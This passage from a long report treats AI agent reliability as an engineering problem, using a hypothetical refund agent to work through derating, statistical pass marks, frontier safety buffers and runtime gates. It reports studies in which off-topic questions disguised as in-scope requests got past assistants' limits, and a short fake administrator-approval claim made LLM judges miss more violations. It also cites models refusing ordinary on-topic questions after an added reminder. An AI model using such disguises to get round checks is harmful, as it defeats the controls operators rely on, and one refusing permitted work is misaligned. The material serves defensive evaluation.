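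Zhao ran a more tightly controlled experiment on length. Each task was a chain of calculations in which the model multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. The 24-step version was identical to the first half of the 48-step version, so any difference in accuracy on those 24 steps had to come from the longer task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. With gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model, the gap between 48 and 96 steps was 31.5 points.

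A shorter task therefore helped these models in two ways, since there were fewer steps to get wrong and they made fewer mistakes on each one. Most of the effect on Qwen came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and asking for more steps made little difference when the lists stayed the same length. For gpt-oss, the lists accounted for about half of the effect. Both models are far smaller than a frontier model, and the arithmetic is artificial, but the result suggests that the amount of text in the model's context can matter more than the number of steps. For the refund agent, that would mean shortening the policy document and the order notes as well as the chat.

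Other evidence shows that models don't always fail less often on shorter tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. The half-life model predicts that an agent with a 10-hour horizon fails 3.4 percent of 30-minute tasks and 0.2 percent of 2-minute ones, a fifteenfold improvement. On Fithian's curve, shortening tasks from 30 minutes to 2 would reduce failures very little.

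The kind of work can also matter more than its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports internal OpenAI figures in which agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). A limit on task length alone would treat both kinds of work the same.

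*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research work. Naam extrapolates METR's results to estimate an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier in September, but derives a horizon of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data, a 133-fold difference. The comparison is rough, because he converts scores on a different capability index into time horizons, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even if the true gap is ten times smaller, a company that derated its agent to half the benchmark horizon would still be giving it research tasks far longer than it could complete reliably.

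Reducing a model's load often reduces failures, but no law guarantees it, and some quantities that look like loads, such as the sampling temperature in Broadwater's tests, aren't. An engineer can halve a transistor's power without testing whether that helps, because how stress affects failure is already known for that type of part. Anyone who derates a model has to measure how each load affects failures on their own cases.

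### Derating the refund agent

The retailer has two obvious limits to lower, the $200 refund cap and the 20-turn maximum. It can't use a time horizon to decide how far to lower either one, because METR counts every unfinished task as a failure, while the agent's rating is based only on forbidden refunds. An agent that gave up on every hard case would have a short time horizon but an excellent rating.

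Lowering the cap to $100 is certain to reduce the worst harm from each failure, because the payment software enforces the cap whatever the model does. At the target rate, the maximum expected loss over 100,000 conversations falls from $20,000 to $10,000, even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

The lower cap makes more work for staff. Suppose one conversation in five ends in a refund, and one refund in ten exceeds $100. Staff would then decide up to 2,000 more cases per 100,000 conversations, which takes 167 hours at five minutes each. Each hour of staff time lowers the retailer's maximum loss by about $60, so the lower cap makes financial sense only if that time is cheap or forbidden refunds do other damage. The extra work corresponds to the oversized part that ECSS warns about.

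Nobody can predict what a 10-turn limit would do. If the agent is equally likely to fail on every turn and most conversations use all 20, the limit would roughly halve the failure rate. If the agent fails because it misreads a clause of the policy on the second turn, the rate would not change. The agent could even do worse, for instance by issuing a refund before asking for the delivery date because it is running out of turns. Some customers will also open a second chat when the first one ends. The failure rate per conversation would then fall while the number of forbidden refunds per order stayed the same, so the retailer should measure both.

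Testing the shorter limit takes many audits when failures are this rare. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the retailer would need about 47,000 conversations under each limit. At five minutes per audit, that is nearly 8,000 hours of reading, more than 30 times what the original rating required. Unless software can do most of the checking, the retailer should claim only that the lower cap reduces harm and leave the failure rate in its rating unchanged.

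## Guard-banding: setting the pass mark stricter than the claim

Guard-banding changes only the test, while derating changes how the retailer runs its agent. The retailer still claims at most 1 forbidden refund in 1,000 conversations, but it passes the agent only if the rate in testing is clearly lower than that. The gap between the claim and the pass mark allows for measurement error, so it should be wider when that error is larger.

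### Two limits instead of one

OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide to deciding whether a product meets its specification, distinguishes between two limits. The tolerance limit T applies to the true value, which nobody can observe directly. The acceptance limit A applies to the measured value. For an upper limit, the guard band is the difference between them:

> w = T − A

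Suppose a metal part may be at most 100 mm long, and the gauge has a standard uncertainty u (the typical size of its error) of 0.5 mm. If an inspector accepts every part that reads 100 mm or less, a part that reads exactly 100 mm has an even chance of being too long. Lowering the acceptance limit to 99 mm creates a guard band of 2u. Any part that passes then has at most a 2.3 percent chance of being too long.

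ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the international association for laboratory accreditation, gives the risk for several widths:

| Guard band | Chance that an accepted item is out of tolerance |
|---|---|
| None | Up to 50% |
| 1.66 u | Under 5% |
| 2 u | Under 2.5% |
| 3 u | Under 0.16% |
| 6 u | Under 1 in a million |

These figures are for the worst case, an item that reads exactly at the acceptance limit. They also assume the errors follow a bell curve. This assumption matters most in the last row, because few laboratories have enough data to check how often errors that large occur.

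A wider band also rejects more good items. In one of OIML's examples, a machine makes resistors that should be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500 ohms, and 10 percent are not. The manufacturer checks them with a meter whose standard uncertainty is 0.04 ohms and accepts only those that read within 0.18 ohms of 1,500. Of every 100 resistors, it accepts 84, including 1 bad one, and rejects 16, including 7 good ones. This cuts the proportion of bad resistors among those it sells to about 1 percent, but 44 percent of the resistors it rejects are good.

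The 1 percent is an average over all the resistors the manufacturer accepts. On the same assumptions, a resistor that reads exactly 0.18 ohms too high has about a 16 percent chance of being out of tolerance. ILAC therefore separates the average risk from the risk for a particular item. Someone who buys resistors by the thousand can rely on the average, but the retailer has only one agent and needs to know the risk for that agent.

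### Better testers need less margin

Chip manufacturers use guard bands because no two testers agree exactly, and one tester can give different readings for the same chip. Yeh and Chen (2023), in *Multiple Retest Systems for Screening High‑Quality Chips*, calculate how many good chips are rejected as the guard band widens. They model a chip that must respond within 1,165 picoseconds, which 95 percent of the chips produced can do. With a tester whose errors have a standard deviation of 40 picoseconds, a guard band of 83 picoseconds lets 300 bad chips per million through. Widening the band to 128 picoseconds reduces that to 10 per million, but the share of chips that pass falls from 78 to 63 percent, which means about a third of the good chips are rejected.

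A more accurate tester wastes far fewer:

| Standard deviation of the tester's error | Chips passed, allowing 300 bad per million | Chips passed, allowing 10 bad per million |
|---|---|---|
| 60 picoseconds | 60% | 37% |
| 40 picoseconds | 78% | 63% |
| 20 picoseconds | 90% | 85% |

These figures are calculated from bell curves, not measured in a factory, but they show that a strict quality target is much more expensive to meet with a poor instrument. The most accurate testers can cost several million dollars, so a manufacturer has to weigh that price against the cost of the good chips it would throw away with a less accurate one.

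A factory can also check whether its guard band is wide enough. EESemi.com's *Electrical Test Guard Bands* (2006) describes a common arrangement in which every chip goes through a production test with tightened limits. Before shipping a batch, the manufacturer retests a sample of the chips that passed against the limits on the data sheet. All of them should pass, and if one doesn't, the manufacturer holds the whole batch.

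### The refund agent's pass mark

The retailer is measuring a failure rate instead of a length, and its main source of error is chance. An agent that fails in exactly 10 of every 10,000 conversations on average might fail 6 times in one test and 14 times in the next. The clean-trial formula from the section on measurement covers only a run without failures. For x failures in n conversations, the upper 95 percent limit is the rate p at which x or fewer failures would occur only 5 percent of the time:

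> P(at most x failures in n conversations, if the rate is p) = 0.05

In a test of 10,000 conversations, 4 failures give an upper limit of 9.15 per 10,000, which supports the retailer's claim of 10. Five failures give 10.5, which is too high. The pass mark is therefore 4. The claim allows 10, so the guard band is 6 failures wide.

The next table compares this pass mark with the naive one, which accepts any agent that fails no more than 10 times.

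| Agent's true failures per 10,000 | Chance of passing with a pass mark of 10 | Chance of passing with a pass mark of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 5 | 99% | 44% |
| 10 | 58% | 3% |
| 12 | 35% | 0.8% |
| 15 | 12% | 0.1% |

Without a guard band, an agent that is 20 percent worse than the claim passes about a third of the time. With one, that agent almost never passes, but an agent twice as good as the claim fails more often than it passes. To be fairly sure of passing, the retailer needs an agent about five times better than its claim.

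A longer test works like a more accurate chip tester. At five minutes per audit:

| Test conversations | Expected failures at the claimed limit | Pass mark | Chance that an agent twice as good as the claim passes | Audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 3 | 0 | 22% | 250 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4 | 44% | 833 hours |
| 100,000 | 100 | 83 | Over 99.9% | 8,333 hours |

The band shrinks from 100 percent of the expected failures to 60 percent and then 17 percent. The shortest test is the most efficient way to support the claim if the agent is extremely good, but a poor choice if the agent is only twice as good as it needs to be.

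A grader that misses failures lowers the pass mark further. OIML's method assumes that the inspector has already corrected every known systematic error, so the guard band covers only what remains. If the grader misses a fifth of forbidden refunds, the retailer must first divide the measured limit by 0.8. Four detected failures then give 9.15 / 0.8 = 11.4 per 10,000, which exceeds the claim, while three give 9.7, so the pass mark drops to 3.

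The same correction applies when the retailer is unsure how good the grader is. In the earlier example, a grader that caught all 29 planted failures had shown only that it catches at least 90 percent, and 9.15 / 0.9 is still slightly above 10. The pass mark would be 3 even if the grader in fact missed nothing. With 34 planted failures, all caught, the retailer could support a figure of 91.5 percent and return to a pass mark of 4. Planting five more cases is much cheaper than auditing thousands more conversations. (As before, the combined claim holds at only 90 percent confidence.)

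### What a failed test means

An agent that fails five times misses the pass mark, but five failures don't show that the claim is false. Showing that at 95 percent confidence would take 16 failures, so 5 to 15 failures don't establish whether the claim is true.

OIML also describes guard bands on this other side of the limit. If a radar gun has an uncertainty of 2 percent, police who want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h should issue a ticket only at readings of 107 or above. A regulator accusing the retailer of a false claim would be in a similar position to the police and would reasonably demand the 16 failures. The retailer should have to meet the pass mark of 4 because it is asking customers to trust the claim.

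ILAC allows laboratories to report these in-between results as a "conditional pass" or "conditional fail", depending on which side of the tolerance limit the reading falls. It also expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before measuring, because the same reading can pass under one guard band and fail under another.

Agreeing on the pass mark in advance is not enough if the retailer can keep testing new versions of the agent. Suppose it tests 20 different sets of instructions, and every version has a true rate of 12 per 10,000. Each has a 0.8 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 14 percent. The retailer would then deploy that version with a valid-looking certificate. The simplest remedy is to use the first round of tests only to choose a version, then rate that version on a fresh set of conversations.

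### Buffers against dangerous capabilities

Frontier developers use a similar idea to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) defined "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose heightened risk without further protection. One was the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. The company planned "early warning evaluations" that a model would pass before it reached such a level, leaving what it called an adequate safety buffer.

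This buffer mainly allows for capability gains between tests. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models every time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) rose sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. A model just below a critical level in one test could be well above it by the next. Metrologists have the same problem with instruments that drift between calibrations.

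A buffer of this kind can be calculated if the capability has a scale. Imagine a test scored out of 100 on which the critical level corresponds to 70 points. If a sixfold rise in effective compute adds up to 12 points, and the score has a standard uncertainty of 3, the alert should sound at

> 70 − 12 − (2 × 3) = 52

The first deduction covers growth before the next test, and the second covers measurement error. A developer would need a third if it expected outsiders to get more out of the model than its own testers had.

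Version 1.0 also specified that if a model triggered the alert before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would either pause further development or deployment, or take extra steps such as running more precise evaluations. Like a better chip tester, a more precise evaluation has a smaller measurement error, which allows a narrower band.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) no longer included the sixfold and three-month figures in its main text, and promised only regular evaluations of the most powerful models. It kept the buffer, and the company said it might test more often or move the alert threshold if progress became too fast for the buffer.

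Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps both the buffer and the alert thresholds. Google now assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, except for some low-risk releases. It reassesses later versions if they gain enough capability to undermine the earlier conclusion. It sets the alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels but gives no figure for the distance between them, the expected growth between assessments or the error of the tests. Nothing in the framework indicates that Google derived the distance from a measured error.

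The number is missing for a good reason. OIML's method is for a property that a single quantity can describe and that has essentially one true value. The amount of help a model gives an amateur weapons maker has no agreed unit, and it depends on who is asking and what tools they have. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective judgement, and an alert threshold can draw on expert opinion as well as test scores.

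The lack of a number also makes the buffer easy to move. If a model crosses an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, Google's response may include updating the threshold. This can be legitimate, because an early warning test may turn out to be too easy. But Google can revise its threshold after seeing the result, whereas ILAC's rule has the parties fix the acceptance limit before they see the reading. Outsiders could more easily trust a revision if Google published the old threshold, the new one and the evidence for the change.

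Google's first critical level for AI research leaves little room for a buffer. A model reaches it when it "has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The acceleration has already happened by then, so any warning has to come from another measurement.

Version 3.1 also adds "tracked capability levels", lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. Each one marks a lesser harm that needs its own safeguards, rather than serving as a guard band for a critical level. Google doesn't define alert thresholds for them.

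Anthropic's margin is also a matter of judgement. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026, includes no numerical buffer in its table of capability thresholds. The company says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, and it accepts that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

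The threshold for automated AI research does contain numbers. It can be met if AI progress reaches double the usual rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Anthropic compares the new rate both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Like the 107 km/h reading, the second comparison prevents false alarms, because an unusually fast year would not count by itself. It does not prevent a late alarm, although Anthropic can also act when it only expects a doubling. Earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, which Anthropic says in its policy may be sensible to add, would be closer to a guard band.

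### A width based on past errors

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to the metrologist's approach. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a serious risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible changes in the model, weaknesses in the assessment, and the chance that safeguards will fail. The Code doesn't set how wide the margin should be, but it suggests considering, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer that keeps a record of that accuracy can calculate a margin from it.

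OpenAI has published a record of this kind for ordinary misbehaviour. In its replayed conversations, described in the section on measurement, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate it found after release. The retailer could apply those factors to its own simulated conversations:

| Possible underestimate | Limit the test must support | Pass mark in 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
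| None | 10 per 10,000 | 4 |
| Factor of 2 | 5 per 10,000 | 1 |
| Factor of 5 | 2 per 10,000 | None: even 0 failures is not enough |

For a factor of five, the retailer would need nearly 15,000 conversations without a forbidden refund. An agent with a simulated failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the claim, would pass only 22 percent of the time. Covering OpenAI's worst underestimate for GPT-5.4, a factor of about 21, would take about 63,000 such conversations.

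The OpenAI figures come from different failures in a different product, so the retailer should use them only until it has its own. It can get those by auditing a random sample of live conversations after each release and comparing the result with the forecast, much as a chip factory retests part of each batch. If its simulations are accurate, the retailer can raise the pass mark. If not, improving the simulated customers and payment system will probably cost less than running ever longer tests.

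### Spare margin when the data change

Conformal methods, which set a threshold from labelled cases, have a small guard band built in. Suppose the retailer's software gives every proposed refund a doubt score and sends the most doubtful ones to staff. Lowering the threshold sends more of them, and so can only reduce the number of forbidden refunds that the agent makes alone. To keep the expected error rate below α, the retailer chooses a threshold that leaves at most k errors among n labelled conversations, where

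> (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

For 10,000 conversations and a limit of 1 in 1,000, k is 9. This is much more lenient than the pass mark of 4 because the promise is weaker. If the retailer repeats the whole procedure many times, the average error rate will be below the limit, but any single threshold may leave the error rate above it.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the labelled cases and later ones could be swapped without changing the statistics. CARE, a conformal study from June 2026, tested thresholds set on one dataset and used on another, which breaks this assumption. The formal guarantee no longer applied, but the error rate stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 such transfers because spare margin absorbed much of the change.

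The result is encouraging for anyone who leaves more margin than the formula requires. If an agent's true rate is 4 per 10,000, that rate can rise to two and a half times as much, whatever the cause, before it exceeds a claim of 10 per 10,000. But 20 transfers are a small sample. Even if they were independent, one miss in 20 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 22 percent, and transfers that share a dataset are not independent. The retailer also can't tell from its test results alone whether its next change of customers or products will resemble the 19 transfers that stayed within the limit or the one that didn't.

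## Keeping a deployed system inside its bounds

A rating applies only while the conditions in E hold, so something has to check those conditions during use and act when one fails. The easiest option is to write the limits into the model's instructions and rely on the model to refuse requests outside them.

### Relying on instructions

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well models keep to an assigned job. They wrote instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human resources helper. The instructions listed what each assistant should handle and what it had to refuse, with examples and a standard reply for requests outside its job. Each model then played all 21 assistants and received three kinds of question:

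- 50 questions per assistant that belonged to its job
- 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions on unrelated subjects
- the same 3,351 questions after another model had disguised them as part of the job

For a medical scheduler, a disguised question might present an algebra problem as something a patient needs solved before booking. The English results for seven of the models were:

| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
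|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both leading models in 2025, but one answered more than a third of the disguised questions and the other answered fewer than one in a hundred, so a company can't assume that a capable model will stay on topic. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of the disguised questions but hardly any of the plain ones. People would be unlikely to predict this from how hard the questions look to them. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

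The questions were harmless. Lei and colleagues argue that a model that fails to refuse an obviously unrelated question can't be trusted with a more complicated policy. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and answering a trivia question is quite different from issuing a refund that the policy forbids.

One of their smaller experiments gives a better reason for concern. They gave five open models, each acting as the human resources helper, a disguised question that the model was likely to answer, and then a second one. After the first question, Llama-3.3's refusal rate on disguised questions fell from 69 percent to 3 percent, and a smaller Qwen-3 model's fell from 95 to 70 percent. One failure in a conversation made the next more likely, so a system that detects a breach should end the conversation or hand it to a person.

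Lei and colleagues also tried adding one of two reminders after each user message. The first tells the model to forget the text above and focus on its instructions, and the second asks it to reduce the question to its simplest form before responding. The first raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4 to 85 percent, while the model still accepted 98 percent of on-topic questions. Either reminder raised GPT-5's refusals of these disguised questions from 63 to about 74 percent. But the first also made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43 percent of on-topic questions, up from 3 percent, and in Hindi it made Mistral refuse 81 percent, up from 33. A wording that works for one model can make another much worse, as with the instructions in Vishwarupe and colleagues' experiment.

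### Checks at three moments

Bensalem and colleagues, whose autonomy envelope appeared in the section on writing down the bounds, put the checks outside the model. They propose three layers because the information needed for the checks arrives at three stages. The system starts with only the request and the rules. After it observes its surroundings, it can check whether conditions are acceptable. It can detect that an action is going wrong only while the action is under way.

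Each layer has a contract, which states that if an assumption holds, the layer delivers a guarantee with a certain probability. The guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next. For their care-home robot, the chain is:

| Layer | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | An authorised caregiver made the request | The plan includes only permitted rooms and breaks no policy |
| World | The plan layer's guarantee holds | The robot acts only in certified conditions and below a set speed |
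| Execution | The world layer's guarantee holds | The robot hits nobody and limits the force of its arm |

The plan layer would reject a route that takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras running. The execution layer stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor. It depends on the world layer before it, because a robot wrongly allowed to go too fast may be unable to stop in time.

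Later layers also report back to earlier ones. If moved furniture is blocking the delivery point, the execution layer reports this so that the earlier layers can revise the plan. When a layer can no longer keep its guarantee, it triggers a fallback, such as dropping part of the plan, handing over to a person, or entering a minimal risk condition, which for a robot could be a safe stop.

The refund agent needs checks at the same three moments. Suppose a customer opens two chats about one order and asks for $150 in each. In each chat, the agent looks up the order, finds no earlier refunds, and proposes a payment below the $200 cap. Only a check in the payment software, run when the second payment is made, can catch that the total would reach $300. The software also has to check the total and record the new payment in a single step, or two simultaneous payments could both pass.

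Bensalem and colleagues claim to prove that at least three layers are necessary. They allow for a single program that performs the checks in stages, but they count it as three layers with hidden boundaries, so their result is mostly about when to check and less about how many separate components to build. They do give a good reason to separate the layers, which is that an auditor can then measure each layer's failure rate.

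### Chains and backups

Suppose each of the three layers keeps its guarantee 99 percent of the time. The system fails if any layer fails, and the probability of that can't be more than the three failure probabilities added together, or 3 percent:

> P(safe) ≥ 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97

This bound doesn't assume that the layers fail independently. Out of 10,000 runs, each of the three layers fails in 100. In the worst case, those failures all occur in different runs, and 300 runs go wrong. If they all occur in the same runs, only 100 go wrong, because one failure is enough to spoil a run in a chain.

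A backup works the other way round. If any one of three layers is enough to prevent the harm, the system fails only when all three fail at once:

| How the failures occur | Chain (every layer must hold) | Backup (one layer is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 97% safe | 100% safe |
| Independently | 97.03% safe | 99.9999% safe |
| Always together | 99% safe | 99% safe |

The backup is 10,000 times more likely to fail if failures are simultaneous rather than independent. Layers that rely on the same language model are likely to share failures. Bensalem and colleagues note that in their chain, shared failures make the calculated bound too pessimistic but still valid.

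A company therefore has to work out which of its checks form a chain and which are backups. The refund agent's login check and its spending cap prevent different failures, so both must hold. A second model that reviews each proposed refund is a backup for the agent's own judgement. If the agent proposes a forbidden refund in 1 of every 100 conversations and the reviewer misses 1 in 10 of those refunds, the retailer might expect one to get through in every 1,000 conversations. But the true rate could be as high as 1 in 100 if the reviewer's miss rate was measured on other cases and both models misread the same clause of the policy, so the retailer has to test the two together.

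The chain's bound is also weak unless every layer is very reliable. In Bensalem and colleagues' illustration, layers that are 95, 90 and 92 percent reliable guarantee only 77 percent reliability overall. For the bound to support the retailer's target of 1 in 1,000, each of three layers could fail at most once in 3,000 conversations. Showing this for all three with 95 percent overall confidence would take about 12,300 trials per layer without a failure, compared with 2,995 for the agent as a whole. Layers reduce testing mainly when some are simple enough for engineers to verify by inspecting the code, so that only the others need statistical evidence.

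### What a gate can enforce

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out the limits of a gate, a program that allows or blocks each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. The paper's example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules. It may not transfer more than a set total to any recipient in a day, send anything after the user revokes its access, or email personal information to anyone not on an approved list.

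Ordinary code can check the first two rules exactly. Ray proves that a gate can stop every violation of a rule without blocking anything legitimate if and only if the rule meets two conditions. Every violation must become definite at a particular step, and the gate must be able to track the history it needs to recognise that step. A spending cap meets both conditions.

The rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" has no definite moment of violation, because the confirmation could always still come. If the gate allows a payment, it can't take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may be blocking one that the assistant would have confirmed. A company can often avoid this problem by rewriting the rule. "No payment until the confirmation has gone out" is violated at the moment a payment is made without a confirmation, so a gate can enforce it.

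Ray also considers whether software can check the rules themselves, for instance to find out whether a rule can ever block anything. No program can answer that for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero. A program can do so under stricter limits, which include using only counters that never fall and comparing each with a fixed number. A cap on the total refunded for an order fits those limits.

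The rule about personal information is harder because it depends on what a text means. The gate needs a judge, usually a language model, to score each action, and it blocks any action that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more legitimate actions. Ray shows that for any given information, this trade-off has a limit that no combination of judges using only that information can beat. A judge given more information, such as the order record as well as the customer's message, may do better.

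A conformal method can certify how often the judge misses a violation, but sometimes only by blocking everything. Ray tried this with 23 judges on 97 legitimate instructions and 35 malicious ones. With a target of at most 5 percent missed, every judge blocked everything. We can learn little about the judges from this, because the sample was too small for any other result. Ray used half of the malicious instructions, at most 18, to set the threshold. Even if the judge misses none of those, the formula from the section on guard-banding gives (0 + 1) / (18 + 1), or 5.3 percent, which is above the target. By the same formula, certifying a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would take at least 999 labelled violations.

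The 10 percent target was achievable, but meeting it meant blocking many legitimate instructions. Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, missed 1 percent of the malicious instructions and blocked more than three quarters of the legitimate ones. These certificates also hold only if later violations resemble the labelled ones. When Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to the text, 8 of 11 judges missed clearly more violations, with miss rates rising by 20 to 60 percentage points.

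Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. It might give up, or it might try something else that is forbidden. Ray proves that records of an agent running without a gate are not enough, in general, to predict how well the gate will work. In an experiment with a small model as the agent, each setup ran 949 times:

| Gate | Actions blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
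| None | 0% | 45 | 25% |
| Light | 12% | 30 | 24% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 | 18% |

The light gate's improvement could be due to chance. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, it prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on. For the strict gate, the figures were 34 and 5. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs, but the retailer should still run its rating tests with every gate active.

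### The refund agent's controls

The retailer can enforce most of the limits in the refund agent's specification exactly, including the spending cap and the list of tools, because ordinary code can check them without interpreting text. That code can contain bugs, but engineers know how to inspect and test it. The English-only rule is the only limit that depends on a classifier.

Code can also block some of the failures, as in the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby propose. Suppose that 7 of every 10 forbidden refunds break a rule about dates, amounts or excluded products. Enforcing those rules in the payment software would cut a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 10,000, provided the agent doesn't respond to the blocks by making other mistakes. The remaining failures depend on judgement, such as whether "it stopped working" describes a fault or misuse. The retailer then needs a separate way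 to grade its tests, because a bug in the payment rules would go unnoticed if the same code did the grading.

Keeping the agent on topic is much harder. The refund rating doesn't require it, but the retailer may want to stop the agent from giving medical advice. Suppose 200 of its 10,000 daily conversations include a medical question, and a classifier catches 95 percent of those while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest. Each day it would miss 10 medical conversations and send 386 conversations to staff, of which 196 contain no medical question. At five minutes each, the 386 would take about 32 hours of staff time. A lower threshold would catch some of the missed 10 but wrongly flag more conversations. The retailer can publish a measured miss rate for this limit, but it can't promise that the agent will never discuss medicine.

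After a failed check puts the agent in its minimal risk condition, a normal-looking next message from the customer shouldn't be enough to restore the refund tool, because one failure can make others more likely. The minimal risk condition relies on a staff member taking over, so the retailer also has to plan for the hours when nobody is on duty. During those hours, the software should be able to reach a safe state by itself, for example by disabling the tool, queuing the request and telling the customer when to expect a reply.

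### Waymo's freeway restriction

As the first section described, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November 2026, after three of the cars entered a construction closure. This narrowed the operating domain of a system already in public use. The restriction applied to Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

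The order covered only California, but Waymo paused freeway trips nationwide. It continued to run trips on city streets and to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year. The first began in May. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo's June recall filing described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) describes the return in late July, after a software update meant to improve how the cars handled closures and construction. About three months later, cars were driving into a closure again. A developer has to show that a repair works, and the update alone was not enough evidence.

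Waymo's overall safety record is good. The company calculates that over 271 million driverless miles, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (Loupia 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). Waymo puts the reduction at 82 percent, which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering roughly 50 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). Hughes (2026) cautions in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data are much harder to sort through for automated vehicles than for human drivers.

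This record is compatible with the DMV's decision because they concern different kinds of failure. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there was no collision when the three cars entered the closure, so the incident would not appear in a count of injury crashes. The DMV acted because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where, its spokesperson told KQED, construction workers and equipment were present. An average over all roads can also look excellent even if the cars handle one uncommon situation badly.

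Because Waymo's service was already divided by type of road, the DMV could withdraw access to freeways and leave city streets open. It could also set a specific condition for restoring freeway access. Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. The DMV gave no date for a decision.

The ban covers whole freeways, although the main problem was construction zones. The first section described this remedy for cars that can't reliably recognise roadworks. The retailer could do something similar if audits showed that its agent mishandled claims about broken goods. The agent might not recognise every such claim, but the payment software could use product codes to send all refunds for glass and ceramics to staff. Customers returning an undamaged vase would then wait longer for their money.

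## When deployment differs from the test conditions

The controls in the previous section check one conversation or order at a time. They don't limit how common each kind of conversation is, but the refund agent's failure rate depends on that.

Suppose the agent issues a forbidden refund in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, but in 1 of every 50 about orders paid partly with a gift card. During testing, gift-card orders make up 1 percent of conversations. The overall failure rate is then

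> 0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1/50 ≈ 3 in 10,000

This is well below the claimed limit of 10 in 10,000, and the agent would pass the retailer's 10,000-conversation test about 82 percent of the time. In January, customers spend the gift cards they received at Christmas, and the share rises to 10 percent:

> 0.90 × 1/10,000 + 0.10 × 1/50 ≈ 21 in 10,000

The failure rate is now seven times as high and more than twice the claimed limit. The model, its instructions and the refund policy have not changed, and every conversation is still inside E, the set of permitted conditions. The claim became false when the gift-card share passed 4.5 percent, and the specification sets no limit on that share.

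This is a serious problem for the comparison with a transistor. Unlike the agent's average, a transistor's limit holds no matter how the designer divides the device's time among the permitted conditions.

### Three ways the cases can change

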